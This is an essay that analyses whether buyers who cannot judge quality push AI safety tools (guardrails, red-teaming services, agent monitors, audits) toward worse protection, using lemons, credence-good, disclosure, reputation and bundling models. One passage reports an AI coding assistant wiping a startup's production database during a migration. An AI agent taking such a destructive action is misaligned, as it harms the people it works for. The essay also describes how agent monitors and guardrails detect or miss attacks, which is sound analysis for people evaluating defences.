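# Do buyers who cannot judge quality drive AI safety tooling toward worse protection?

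## The tools, the buyers and the claim to be tested

AI safety tools are products and services that companies buy to make the AI systems they deploy safer. A bank might put a chatbot on its website, or a retailer might let an AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as sending email or issuing refunds) deal with customers. Such companies usually build on a model that another company trained and add protection around it. That protection may include a filter on messages, a paid test attack on the system before launch, or a monitor that tracks what the agent does.

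Some worry that most buyers in this market cannot tell a good tool from a poor one. According to this argument, they choose what is cheap, familiar or already part of another contract, so better products lose sales and the people who use AI systems end up with worse protection than they could have had. The argument is plausible, but it has several parts, and evidence for one part is easy to mistake for evidence for all of them.

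### Four kinds of tool

A guardrail is software that screens what goes into or comes out of an AI model and blocks or flags content it classifies as harmful. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one alongside Bedrock, its service for renting out AI models. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, this guardrail filters undesirable content and protects sensitive information in both user messages and model replies. Many guardrails also check for prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow an outsider's instructions instead of its operator's.

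A red-teaming tool attacks the customer's own system to find its weaknesses. Automated tools use one language model to write and improve attack prompts against another, as Schulhoff explains in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. Schulhoff ran an early public competition in prompt injection and sells courses on the subject.

An agent monitor follows the steps an agent takes and raises an alarm when the agent departs from its task. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 case in which an AI coding assistant wiped a startup's production database during a migration that should have been routine. A monitor is meant to stop such a run before the deletion.

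Evaluations and audits are assessments of an AI system, often by an outside firm. The British Standards Institution, for example, sells a service that examines a system's algorithms, models and datasets to check that it performs as intended.

### Who buys and who sells

The buyer is often a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for a company's computer security, but other people in the company also have a say. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* describes data scientists who add guardrails under time pressure because a filter doesn't require retraining the model, while legal and privacy teams worry about liability and often misunderstand what the filter covers. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, who wrote the paper, work for Luminos.AI, an AI risk company, so they have an interest in the conclusion that guardrails need supplementing.

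Many organisations have bought nothing yet. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports a survey of 113 CISOs in which 19% had defences against prompt injection, 16% used red teaming made for AI, and 15% filtered their models' outputs. These figures measure coverage, the share of organisations that have any protection of a given kind. The sample is small, but such low coverage suggests that "worse protection" can mean having no protection as well as having a poor tool.

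Platform vendors, such as AWS and Microsoft, sell protection together with a cloud, an operating system, an AI model or a broad security suite. Specialist vendors sell one kind of protection on its own. The line between them is shifting because large security companies have been buying specialists. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists SentinelOne's purchase of Prompt Security for about $250 million. A separate, more scattered group of sellers provides audits. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market and calls the quality of what they sell "currently unclear".

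### Why a buyer cannot see the misses

Two numbers describe how well a guardrail or monitor works. The detection rate is the share of real attacks or harmful items it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a test of a guardrail for AI agents on 2,000 messages. In its baseline form, the guardrail blocked 747 of the 996 messages it should have blocked (a detection rate of 75%) and 37 of the 1,004 harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 3.7%). A version that combined an allowlist with a blocklist caught 98% of the messages it should have blocked, but it also blocked 8.2% of the harmless ones.

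Half the messages in that test were ones a guardrail should block. The share in real traffic is far smaller, which changes what a buyer sees. Suppose a company's chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts in a month, 100 of them attacks, and the company is comparing two guardrails that both have a false-positive rate of 1%.

| In one month | 90% detection | 80% detection | Can the buyer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
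| Attacks caught | 90 | 80 | Only by sorting through the alarms |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 | Only by sorting through the alarms |
| Total alarms | 10,089 | 10,079 | Yes |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 20 | No |

The worse tool lets through twice as many attacks, but the number of alarms, the only figure the buyer sees without effort, differs by ten in ten thousand. Chance alone moves the count of false alarms by about 100 from one month to the next, which hides the difference. Sorting the alarms by hand, at a minute each, takes about 168 hours, a month of one person's work, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred turns out to be real. Even then the buyer learns only that the tool caught 90 attacks, not whether there were 100 or 200 in total, because missed attacks leave no record.

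Security researchers studied the problem of false alarms long before chatbots. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would still be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 98% would be false. Axelsson also cited studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. No such experiments had been done in computer security at the time, so the point at which security staff would stop checking alarms was a guess.

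The way out is to test the tool with attacks that the buyer already knows to be attacks. How many does that take? Medical researchers face the same question when they compare two treatments, and the formula in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* carries over directly. For detection rates p and q, with m their average, the number of test attacks per tool is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²

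The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference. To tell 90% from 80%, the formula becomes (0.990 + 0.420)² ÷ 0.01, or 199 attacks per tool. A published table from MRC CBU, *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, gives 201. Telling 95% from 90% takes more than 430 attacks per tool. A buyer can run the same attacks through both tools, which cuts the number to collect by about half or more.

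A sales demonstration with 20 attacks falls far short of this, and the 80% tool would tie or beat the 90% tool about one time in four.

Even a large company may struggle to assemble two hundred test attacks, because they have to resemble the attacks that will come. Schulhoff complains that vendors usually test their guardrails on a fixed set of prompts that people wrote to attack other models, which makes the guardrails look better than they are. Felicia and colleagues found real incidents of agents going wrong too rare for statistics, so they generated their test runs with language models, starting from 127 known incident patterns. They also found that a monitor can have a good detection rate and still be poor. One with 847 pattern rules flagged 86% of the bad runs, but over three-quarters of its alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong.

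Vendors' own claims do not give buyers enough information to judge quality. AWS promises in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) that the filters block "up to 88%" of harmful content. That is a maximum, and a buyer would also need the false-positive rate and the make-up of the test to compare it with a rival's figure. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the documentation for its detector of prompt attacks, lists the eight languages the company trained and tested the product on. It also advises customers to do their own testing in all cases, which is sound advice but leaves the difficult work of evaluation to the buyer.

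### Goods judged before purchase, in use, or never

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970, and Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, because shoppers can inspect them before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, because buyers learn its quality by drinking it. Buyers cannot judge the quality of a credence good even after using it. The usual example is a car repair, after which the car runs again but the owner does not know whether it needed the new part.

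AI safety tools are mixtures of all three.

| Tool | Judged before purchase | Judged in use | Hard to judge even after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Price, languages, fit with the existing cloud contract | Delay, false alarms | Attacks missed |
| Red-teaming tool | Price, systems it can attack | Whether the reported weaknesses are real | Weaknesses it never found |
| Agent monitor | Price, agents it can follow | False alarms, interrupted work | Harmful runs missed |
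| Evaluation or audit | Price, the auditor's name | Speed, clarity of the report | Whether the verdict is right |

For every tool, the quality that protects people falls in the last column. False alarms sit one column earlier because customers and staff complain about them. Those complaints give vendors a reason to tune their products to flag less.

Red-teaming tools are easier to check than other safety tools in one respect, since the buyer can rerun an attack and watch it succeed. But Schulhoff argues that automated red teaming finds something wrong with every current model, so a long list of findings does little to distinguish a good tool from a mediocre one.

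In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) emphasize instead that the seller of a credence good knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. The customer can get too little treatment, get more than the problem called for, or pay for an expensive treatment and receive a cheap one. All three have plausible counterparts in AI safety tooling. A guardrail can be too weak for an agent that handles payments. It can be unnecessary on a chatbot with no access to data or tools, which Schulhoff thinks is the common case. An auditor can charge for a thorough examination and deliver a cursory one.

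The risk grows when the same firm diagnoses the problem and sells the remedy. In a typical sale, according to a sketch that Schulhoff calls somewhat speculative, a vendor uses its red-teaming tool to show a CISO that the company's models misbehave, then offers its own guardrail as the fix. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that medicine addresses this conflict of interest by separating doctors from pharmacies.

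Whether a buyer can judge a guardrail's quality depends partly on the buyer. A company that can assemble a few hundred realistic attacks can check the detection rate before it signs a contract. The same guardrail can therefore be a credence good for a regional retailer and close to a search good for a large bank with its own testing team.

### The claim in three links

The claim that ignorant buyers drive protection down is a chain, and each link can break while the others hold.

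1. Buyers cannot see quality.
2. Because they cannot, they choose on price, convenience or brand.
3. Better products then lose sales or investment, and protection falls.

The arithmetic above supports the idea that quality is hard to see, and so does the IANS finding that 71% of the organisations surveyed had never run adversarial tests on their AI systems. A company that has never attacked its own chatbot has no detection rate of its own to go by, but it might rely on one from a published test or a hired expert. The underlying problem is what economists call information asymmetry, in which the seller knows more about the product than the buyer, and an outside tester can reduce it.

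Poor information alone does not determine what buyers choose. Brand may be a fair guide to quality if makers of bad tools lose their reputations. Or buyers may know that the specialist's product is better but take the platform's because it is billed with the platform's other products and needs no new contract. Publishing test scores would then change little, because buyers would not be choosing out of ignorance. Some companies buy no tool at all. An earlier UK government analysis found that customers' poor understanding of AI risks and of the value of assurance was limiting demand.

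Choosing on convenience harms protection only if the convenient product is worse, or if its success deprives a better one of sales or investment. The classic argument for such harm is the economist George Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers who cannot see quality pay an average price and good sellers leave. Harm can also come from distribution advantage, meaning sales that a vendor wins through existing contracts or default settings, whatever the product's quality. Better products are crowded out when they lose sales, investment or independence this way. But when a platform vendor buys a specialist company, the specialist's technology may protect far more customers than the company could have reached alone.

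### What "worse" is compared with

Whether protection has fallen depends on what it is compared with. Three comparisons are common: the best tool on sale, what the same buyer would otherwise have had, and average protection across all organisations. The same event can count as a fall in protection under one comparison and a rise under another.

In a hypothetical group of 100 organisations, 15, in line with the IANS figure for output filters, have a specialist's guardrail with a 90% detection rate, and the other 85 have no guardrail. Their shared cloud provider then adds its own guardrail, with a 60% detection rate, to every contract at no extra charge. This is bundling, the sale of several products for one price. All 100 organisations accept the provider's guardrail, and the 15 drop the specialist's.

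All 100 buyers now have a detection rate 30 points below that of the best tool on sale. Compared with what they would otherwise have had, 15 have lost 30 points and 85 have gained 60, which raises the average detection rate from 13.5% to 60%.

The average counts every organisation equally, but attackers may target some more than others. If the 15 early buyers were banks and hospitals that received more than two-thirds of all attacks, the switch would lower the share of attacks caught. Also, if the specialist loses its customers and then its investors, it will never release the tool it would have built two years later, and tests of the products on the market cannot show how good that tool would have been.

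## How hidden quality can push good products out of a market

The best-known argument that uninformed buyers end up with worse products is about used cars. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) argued that a car that has just left the showroom sells for much less than a new one because its owner has learned whether it is good or a lemon (American slang for a bad car), while buyers cannot tell. Good and bad used cars therefore sell for the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, so most of the cars on sale are lemons.

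### Two guardrails at one price

The same thing can happen with software. Suppose vendors sell two kinds of guardrail, with all figures in thousands of dollars a year. A good one is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 60 to supply. A weak one is worth 30 and costs 10. Buyers know what share of the guardrails on sale are good (call it q), but not which ones, so the most they will pay for any guardrail is the average worth:

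100q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 70q

A good vendor covers its costs only if this comes to at least 60, so q must be at least 3/7, or about 43%.

| Share of good guardrails | Price | Good vendor's profit | Weak vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72 | 12 | 62 |
| 50% | 65 | 5 | 55 |
| 40% | 58 | −2 | 48 |
| 0%, after good vendors leave | 30 | none left | 20 |

At 40% the good vendors leave. Buyers realise that only weak guardrails remain, and the price drops to 30. Plenty of buyers would pay 80 for a good guardrail, and a good vendor would supply it for that, but the sale doesn't happen because the vendor cannot show that its product is good. A high price doesn't prove quality, because a weak vendor can ask for 80 as easily as a good one. A price below 60 does show that a guardrail is weak, since no good vendor could afford to charge so little.

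Akerlof's own example has a continuous range of quality and a worse outcome. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times that. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 want to sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to buyers on average, so nobody pays 1. At any lower price, owners of the better remaining cars also withdraw, and the cars still for sale are worth on average only three-quarters of the price to buyers. No car is sold, even though every sale could have left both sides better off.

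The problem is worse for guardrails than for cars because software vendors, unlike car owners, decide how good their product is. When half the guardrails are good, each good vendor makes a profit of 5 and stays in the market. Any one of them could make 55 by cutting quality, because the price depends on the market's average quality, which a single vendor hardly affects. Akerlof noted that the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers rather than to the seller who supplied it. The share of good guardrails can therefore start above 43% and fall below it.

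### Security products as lemons

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used Akerlof's model to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones even in competitive markets. He also pointed out that the first copy of a software package may cost millions while later copies cost very little. A car owner who dislikes the price keeps the car, but a vendor that has already built a good guardrail will go on selling it at 58, because most of the 60 it costs to supply was spent on development and can't be recovered. The low price affects whether the vendor pays for the next version, so a good product may stay on sale for years but stop improving.

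Most of Anderson's paper is about incentives, which can lead to bad protection even when buyers know what they are buying. The clearest case is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they bore the cost of failures. Similarly, if a retailer's chatbot leaks a customer's details and the customer bears most of the loss, the retailer has little reason to pay for a better guardrail, even if it can judge which one is better.

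Anderson also observed that managers often buy products they know are second-rate because choosing a big supplier makes them less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong. Better information would not change these buyers' minds, though Anderson gave no figures for how common such buyers are.

*A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) begins with Secustick, a USB memory stick that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Its maker advertised the approval of the French intelligence service. The Dutch website Tweakers.net found that the stick did not erase itself, that anyone could get round the password, and that the data was not encrypted. Schneier, a well-known security expert, admitted he could not tell whether a rival stick from Kingston was any better, because the makers all claimed the same things.

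Schneier's other example is firewalls, which block unwanted network traffic. More than a hundred competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and according to Schneier the few that won were the easiest to set up and the least annoying, not the most secure. The secure firewalls lost because buyers compared what they could see, and a vendor that spent its money on security had less to spend on convenience. Reviewers made matters worse by measuring things that are easy to count, like packets per second. In Akerlof's car market, by contrast, sellers of good cars withdraw because the average price is too low.

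The essay is an expert's recollection, and Schneier doesn't measure how secure the winners and losers were. Jerry Leichter (2007), in *interesting paper on the economics of security*, a message to a mailing list, quotes another writer who objects to the comparison with used cars because each used car is unique, unlike a security product. One good test of a security product can therefore inform everyone who is thinking of buying it. That is roughly what happened to Secustick, which seems to have gone off the market after Tweakers.net exposed it. But Schneier considered Secustick an exception because it was simple. A firewall is very hard to test well, and by the time a laboratory has finished, the vendor has released a new version. The same goes for guardrails, which vendors update often.

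### When the seller does not know either

In Akerlof's model, a car's owner knows its quality. Ian Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, doubts that sellers of security products know the quality of what they sell, and he classifies markets by who knows the quality.

| | Buyer knows | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Ordinary goods | Lemons, such as used cars |
| **Seller does not know** | Insurance, where customers know their own risks better than the insurer | "Silver bullets", such as security products |

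In software slang, a silver bullet is a product whose makers promise great results without a rational basis. Grigg's example is a burglar alarm. Its owner can check that it beeps when set, but not that it would stop a burglar. Hiring a burglar to test it is awkward, and one burglar would miss some gaps that another might find. The manufacturer has much the same problem, because burglars adapt to whatever it has tested for.

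If Grigg is right that sellers cannot judge quality either, good products no longer leave the market. Akerlof showed that trade continues when buyers and sellers share the same estimate of quality. Suppose every guardrail vendor spends 40 on its product, half the products turn out to be worth 100 and half 30, and nobody can tell which are which. Buyers pay the average, 65, so every vendor earns 25. No vendor has a reason to leave, because those with the better products do not know they are underpaid.

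Vendors still have no incentive to raise average quality. Suppose that spending another 20 on testing would raise a vendor's chance of making a good guardrail from 50% to 90%. The product would then be worth 28 more on average, which is more than the testing costs. But buyers cannot see the extra testing, so they still pay 65, and the vendor skips it. Sellers here know no more than buyers about the quality of the finished product, but they do know how much testing they did, and that is enough to bring back much of the original problem.

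Grigg thinks buyers in such a market copy one another. A company that suffers a breach faces bad publicity as well as the damage itself, and its rivals are quick to say that they had a product the victim lacked. The safest course is therefore to own whatever everyone else owns. Once an industry has settled on the same set of products, any company that drops one invites blame, and a better product has to win over the whole group before it is safe to buy. Chance plays a large part in which products get into the set at the start. Grigg calls the result "best practices", a term he uses critically.

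The remedy also depends on whether vendors know the quality of their own products. If they do, they need to be made to disclose it. If they don't, they have nothing to disclose until someone develops and runs tests that do not yet exist.

Grigg was open about how little evidence there was. The argument that sellers are ignorant rests on anecdotes, and Grigg concedes in a footnote that a seller does at first sight have the advantage of knowing what the product can do. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a blog post on the same side of the argument, cites research by Forrester for Microsoft and the security company RSA. Nearly every company surveyed rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. This is good evidence that buyers are ignorant but, as the post acknowledges, it doesn't settle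 whether sellers are too.

Guardrail vendors probably know more about their product's quality than the alarm maker does, but less than the car owner does. They can run thousands of attacks against their own product, which is far easier than testing an alarm with real burglars, and they see how it behaves for many customers. But if Schulhoff is right that they mostly test on attacks written for other models, they know how well it stops those attacks and have to guess how well it will stop new attacks.

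### A truthful certificate that few buyers can read

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) shows how a trustworthy certificate can fail to solve the problem even when sellers know their quality. The paper models AI services whose errors users struggle to notice, but the model also suits guardrails, since a more careful guardrail usually costs more to run and takes longer to answer.

Two firms compete for buyers who prefer one or the other for reasons unrelated to quality, such as familiarity or fit with existing software, and t measures how strong those preferences are. Each firm chooses high or low quality. High quality gives each user extra reliability worth v, costs the firm c more per user, and adds delay that users count as a loss of ℓ. A high-quality firm can then buy a certificate, which is always truthful, but only a share λ of buyers can understand it. The others see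 only price and speed. On average, buyers therefore value a certified product at λv − ℓ more than a low-quality rival, although its true advantage is v − ℓ.

After both firms have set their best prices, a high-quality firm facing a low-quality rival earns

(3t + λv − ℓ − c)² ÷ 18t

before it pays for the certificate and any fixed cost of development. If both firms stay at low quality, each earns t/2. Comparing the two shows that moving up pays only when λv is greater than ℓ + c, in other words when the part of the benefit that buyers recognise exceeds the extra cost and delay.

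Suppose t = 1, v = 2, c = 0.6 and ℓ = 0.2, leaving out the fixed cost and the price of the certificate. High quality is clearly worth having, since it brings each user a benefit of 2 for a combined cost and delay of 0.8. A firm that stays at low quality earns 0.5 if its rival is also low-quality.

| Buyers who understand the certificate (λ) | Better firm's price | Weaker firm's price | Better firm's market share | Better firm's profit | Weaker firm's profit |
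|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.47 | 1.13 | 43% | 0.376 | 0.642 |
| 40% | 1.60 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.60 | 70% | 0.980 | 0.180 |

When a fifth of buyers understand the certificate, the firm that improves its product loses a quarter of its profit, and its rival gains. Improving breaks even when 40% of buyers understand. When all buyers understand, the improving firm's profit at first rises from 0.5 to 0.98, while its rival's falls to 0.18. The rival then does better by improving too, and both firms go back to earning 0.5, now with the better product.

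Zhang and colleagues call it a "quality trap" when both firms settle on low quality although the market would be better off in total if one of them moved up. This happens in the example with λ at 20%. If one firm improved, 43% of users would each gain 1.2 after costs, and the total gain would be about 0.52, but the firm itself would lose 0.12. If both firms improved, every user would gain 1.2 and each firm would still earn 0.5, so nobody would lose. But either firm could then earn 0.642 by going back to low quality, so the arrangement would not last. A fixed development cost of 0.2 widens the trap by raising the share of buyers who must understand the certificate from 40% to about 67%.

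This failure differs from Akerlof's because no vendor builds a good product, so no vendor of one leaves the market. It also happens without dishonesty, since the certificate is true and anyone may read it.

One of the two simplifications behind this result is that the formula treats all buyers as if they valued reliability at a fifth of its worth, when a fifth of them value it fully. A specialist vendor could charge those buyers a high price and ignore the others. With the rival's price at 1, the specialist's best price would be 2.20, and it would sell to four in five of the informed buyers for a profit of 0.256. An established firm would not give up a profit of 0.5 for that, but a start-up with no existing profit to lose would enter if development cost it less than 0.256. The model is therefore better at explaining why large vendors don't improve their guardrails than at showing that specialists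 can't survive. Banks with their own testing teams may be enough to keep a few specialists in business.

The other simplification is that buyers who cannot read the certificate draw no conclusion from whether a product has one.

### Why good vendors might speak up

Two economists argued in 1981 that buyers treat a seller's silence as a sign of low quality. One of them, Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that might hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Every seller with any apples therefore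 reveals how many there are, so no law needs to require disclosure.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but cannot misreport them. The buyer does best to assume that anything withheld is bad, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

If buyers behaved this way, the quality trap would disappear. Even buyers who couldn't understand a certificate could see which guardrails lacked it, and would think worse of them. So the disagreement between this argument and the model of Zhang and colleagues is largely about how suspicious ordinary buyers are.

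The argument is weaker for guardrails than for boxes of apples, even when buyers are suspicious. A buyer can open a box and count the apples, but missed attacks leave no record. A vendor's promise to catch 90% of attacks is therefore hard to check even after months of use, and a rule against lying has little force when nobody can prove the vendor lied.

Vendors can also make claims that are true but uninformative. A seller who promises "at least six apples" has committed to a minimum, but AWS's claim that its image filters block "up to 88%" of harmful content would be true at any rate from zero to 88%. By Grossman's reasoning, buyers should assume the rate is zero, though they may not.

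Milgrom's result also requires that buyers notice when a seller is holding something back. A vendor that has tested its guardrail on ten kinds of attack can publish the best six results, and only a buyer who knows about the other four will count their absence against the vendor. Grossman discusses a similar difficulty with houses, which can have so many defects that a buyer does not know what to ask. He also accepts that the result fails when disclosure is costly, and a trustworthy test of a guardrail takes hundreds of realistic attacks.

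Grigg's point about ignorant sellers is a stronger objection than any of these. The buyer in the apple story can assume the worst about a seller's silence only because the seller has counted the apples. If many vendors have never measured their detection rate on realistic attacks, their silence may mean only that they have no number to report, so good and bad guardrails can both be sold without one.

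Grossman's second remedy, for products whose quality is too hard to describe or verify, was for the seller to offer a warranty against something both sides can see, such as a car breaking down. A warranty cannot pay out for a missed attack that nobody notices. Grossman was surprised that warranties were not more common, and remarked that one can buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sells the burglar alarm.

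### Why reputation might keep vendors honest

John Neystadt, a reader commenting on Schneier's essay, objected that a used-car seller sells a car once and has no reputation to lose, whereas a software company wants customers to buy the next version. Most economists would make the same objection. Akerlof had already listed brand names among the remedies for hidden quality, because a customer who gets a bad product can retaliate by not buying again.

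Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, gave the standard version of this argument. As Rasmusen (1989) summarises it in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers keep quality high because cheating would risk the profits they expect from future sales. Prices have to be well above cost for this to work, since otherwise sellers would have little profit to lose by cheating.

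The guardrail from the start of this section shows how much depends on customers finding out. A vendor that secretly supplies the weak version saves 50 a year. If its profit from honest dealing is m a year and the interest rate is r, its future honest profits are worth m/r today. Let d be the chance that a year of cheating comes to light and drives its customers away. The vendor stays honest if

d × m/r ≥ 50

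If interest is 10% and discovery is certain, a profit of 5 a year is enough to keep the vendor honest, so the guardrail can sell for 65. If the chance of discovery is one in two, the price must be 70. At one in eight it must be 100, which is all the guardrail is worth to the buyer. If the chance is any lower, the buyer won't accept a price high enough to keep the vendor honest.

These figures overstate the effect of reputation, because they assume that all customers leave once they learn that the vendor has cheated. Anderson's paper describes how costly it is to switch technologies, and customers who would also have to change their cloud contract have more reason to stay. The figures also assume that customers can recognise cheating. But even good guardrails miss some attacks, so a single incident doesn't show that the vendor has cut corners.

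Woods and Moore note in *Cyber warranties* that security products appear to work until an attack takes place, and that commercial secrecy stops companies from pooling what they learn. A company that has had no trouble may take this as a sign that its guardrail is good. Milgrom gives a period without failure as an example of good news about a system, but it can be very weak news. Suppose a company faces 100 attacks a month, finds out about one in every 1,000 that get through, and thinks its guardrail is equally likely to detect 90% or 80% of attacks. The chance of a year without a known failure is 89% with the better guardrail and 79% with the worse one. After such a year, the company should raise its estimate of the chance that it has the better guardrail from 50% to 53%.

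Laws can make failures more visible. Grigg describes what happened after California began requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been lost. Small cases came out steadily, followed in February 2005 by a large one at the data broker ChoicePoint. Its share price fell, and other companies revealed similar losses within a month. Grigg thinks such breaches had been happening all along and companies had kept them quiet. The law let customers react to breaches, but only those the company itself had noticed, and companies will not notice many failures of a guardrail or a monitor.

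Much also depends on how often a tool faces a real test. Grigg compares Barings, the British bank that looked entirely secure until a single breach destroyed it, with Visa, which suffers millions of fraudulent payments a year and can therefore measure how well its defences work. Some AI safety tools are tested often and others rarely. A filter for abusive language fails in front of customers, who complain, so its vendor's reputation should follow its quality fairly closely. A monitor meant to stop an agent from wiping a database may go years without a real test, and until then a good monitor and a useless one have the same record.

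## How bundling changes which protection gets bought

A company that rents an AI model from a cloud provider may find a guardrail already included in the contract. Because the included tool seems free, even a modest doubt that a paid one is better can lead the company to use the included one.

### A free tool against a better one

Suppose a company expects attacks on its chatbot to cost it $200,000 a year without protection. The guardrail in its cloud contract would prevent 60% of that loss. A specialist's guardrail would prevent 80%, but it costs $25,000, plus $10,000 to connect to the company's systems. Switching would save another $40,000 for $35,000. A buyer who is sure of this difference therefore pays for the specialist's guardrail and comes out $5,000 ahead. A buyer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the two tools work equally well expects to save only $20,000 and keeps the bundled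 one.

If the provider sold its guardrail separately for $20,000, the doubtful buyer would choose the specialist's, because it would cost $15,000 more and the expected saving would still be $20,000. The buyer would switch without any change in either tool or in what the buyer knows about them. A buyer must be 87.5% sure that the specialist's tool is better to choose it over a free one, but only 37.5% sure to choose it over one priced at $20,000.

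The size of the loss also matters. Even a buyer with no doubts should keep the free tool if the expected loss is below $175,000, and a buyer at even odds should do so if it is below $350,000. Specialists may therefore keep banks as customers but lose smaller companies.

The provider can give its guardrail away without losing money. Nalebuff (2005), in *Tied and True Exclusion*, uses an example in which Windows sells for 100 and any media player for 1. Microsoft can cut the price of its own player to zero and raise Windows to 101. Customers pay the same total, but a company that sells only media players cannot match a price of zero, because it has no other product to recover the loss on. Similarly, a provider that charges $500,000 for its cloud and $20,000 for its guardrail can charge $520,000 for the bundle, so a customer who prefers the specialist's guardrail has to pay for both guardrails.

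Under a test Nalebuff proposes, a company with market power in one product shuts out rivals with a bundle if the extra charge for the second product is less than the variable cost of supplying it. Running a guardrail costs money on every message, so a free one from a dominant cloud provider would probably fail this test.

### Leverage from one market into another

Many economists and lawyers once doubted that a monopolist could gain by forcing customers to buy a second product. Richard Posner gave the example of a customer who will pay $1 for a computation that needs a second of machine time and ten punch cards. The owner of the only computer can charge 90 cents for the machine time and let the customer buy cards elsewhere at a cent each. If the owner instead makes the customer buy its own cards at 10 cents each, the cards take up the whole dollar and the machine time has to be free, so the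 owner gains nothing.

Whinston (1989) pointed out in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* that this argument assumes that rivals in the second market can supply any quantity at the same unit cost. If rivals have fixed costs, a monopolist can take enough of their sales to drive them out.

Suppose customers value a platform's cloud at 60 more than a basic cloud that anyone can rent at cost, so the platform earns 60 on each customer. The platform's guardrail is worth 50 to a customer and the specialist's is worth 60. Each costs 20 to supply, and the specialist also has fixed costs of 5 per customer in the market.

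| Per customer | Cloud and guardrail sold separately | Sold only together, specialist still competing | Sold only together, specialist gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | 60 for the cloud, 30 for the specialist's guardrail | 70 for the package | 110 for the package |
| Platform's profit | 60 | 50 | 90 |
| Specialist's profit | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Customer's gain after paying | 30 | 40 | 0 |

When the platform sells its cloud service and its guardrail separately, the specialist wins the guardrail business because its product is better. When the platform sells them only as a package, losing a customer also means losing the cloud profit, so the platform cuts its price as far as it must to keep that customer. The specialist can't compete even by selling at cost. Customers benefit from the price war, but once the specialist has gone they pay more for a worse guardrail.

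The platform earns less while it bundles to drive out the specialist, so the strategy pays only if the specialist leaves. The specialist may not believe that the platform will keep bundling, so Whinston stressed ways of making a bundle hard to undo, such as designing the products so that they can't be separated. A specialist that has already paid to develop its product may also keep selling it, although falling sales may prevent it from paying for the next version.

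Whinston found an exception when nobody can use the second product without the first. The monopolist then has no reason to drive out rivals in the second market, because a better add-on makes the first product more valuable and lets the monopolist charge more for it. A cloud owner should therefore welcome a specialist whose guardrail works only on its cloud. A guardrail that works equally well on a competitor's cloud is a bigger threat, because it makes it easier for customers to leave.

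Bundling can also be profitable without driving any rival out of the market, if a product improves as more people use it. Choi, Jeon and Whinston explain this with two buyers in *Tying with Network Effects* (2025). If we apply their example to guardrails and ignore supply costs, one company values a platform's cloud at 85 and another at 60, so the platform charges 60 to keep both. The specialist's guardrail is worth 35 to each company and the platform's is worth 30. Either guardrail is worth 10 more to each company if both use it, perhaps because the vendor learns from attacks on both. If they can choose freely, both companies pick the specialist's.

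Now the platform sells only the package, for 64. The first company gains at least 51 from it, whereas the specialist's guardrail would be worth at most 45 even if it were free. So the first company buys the package whatever the second does. The second then gains 36 from the package, compared with 35 from the specialist's guardrail if it were free and nobody else used it, so it buys the package too. The platform earns 128 instead of 120, and both companies end up with the weaker guardrail.

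Choi and colleagues discuss Microsoft's bundling of its chat program, Teams, with Office. Coworkers benefit from using the same chat program, but users of the same guardrail benefit only if the vendor uses the extra data to improve detection. Scale could help with rare attacks. If an attack reaches one customer in 10,000 each month, a vendor with 1,000 customers will see it about once in ten months, and a vendor with a million customers will see it about a hundred times a month. But missed attacks leave no record, so most of the attacks in a vendor's data will be ones its tool already stops.

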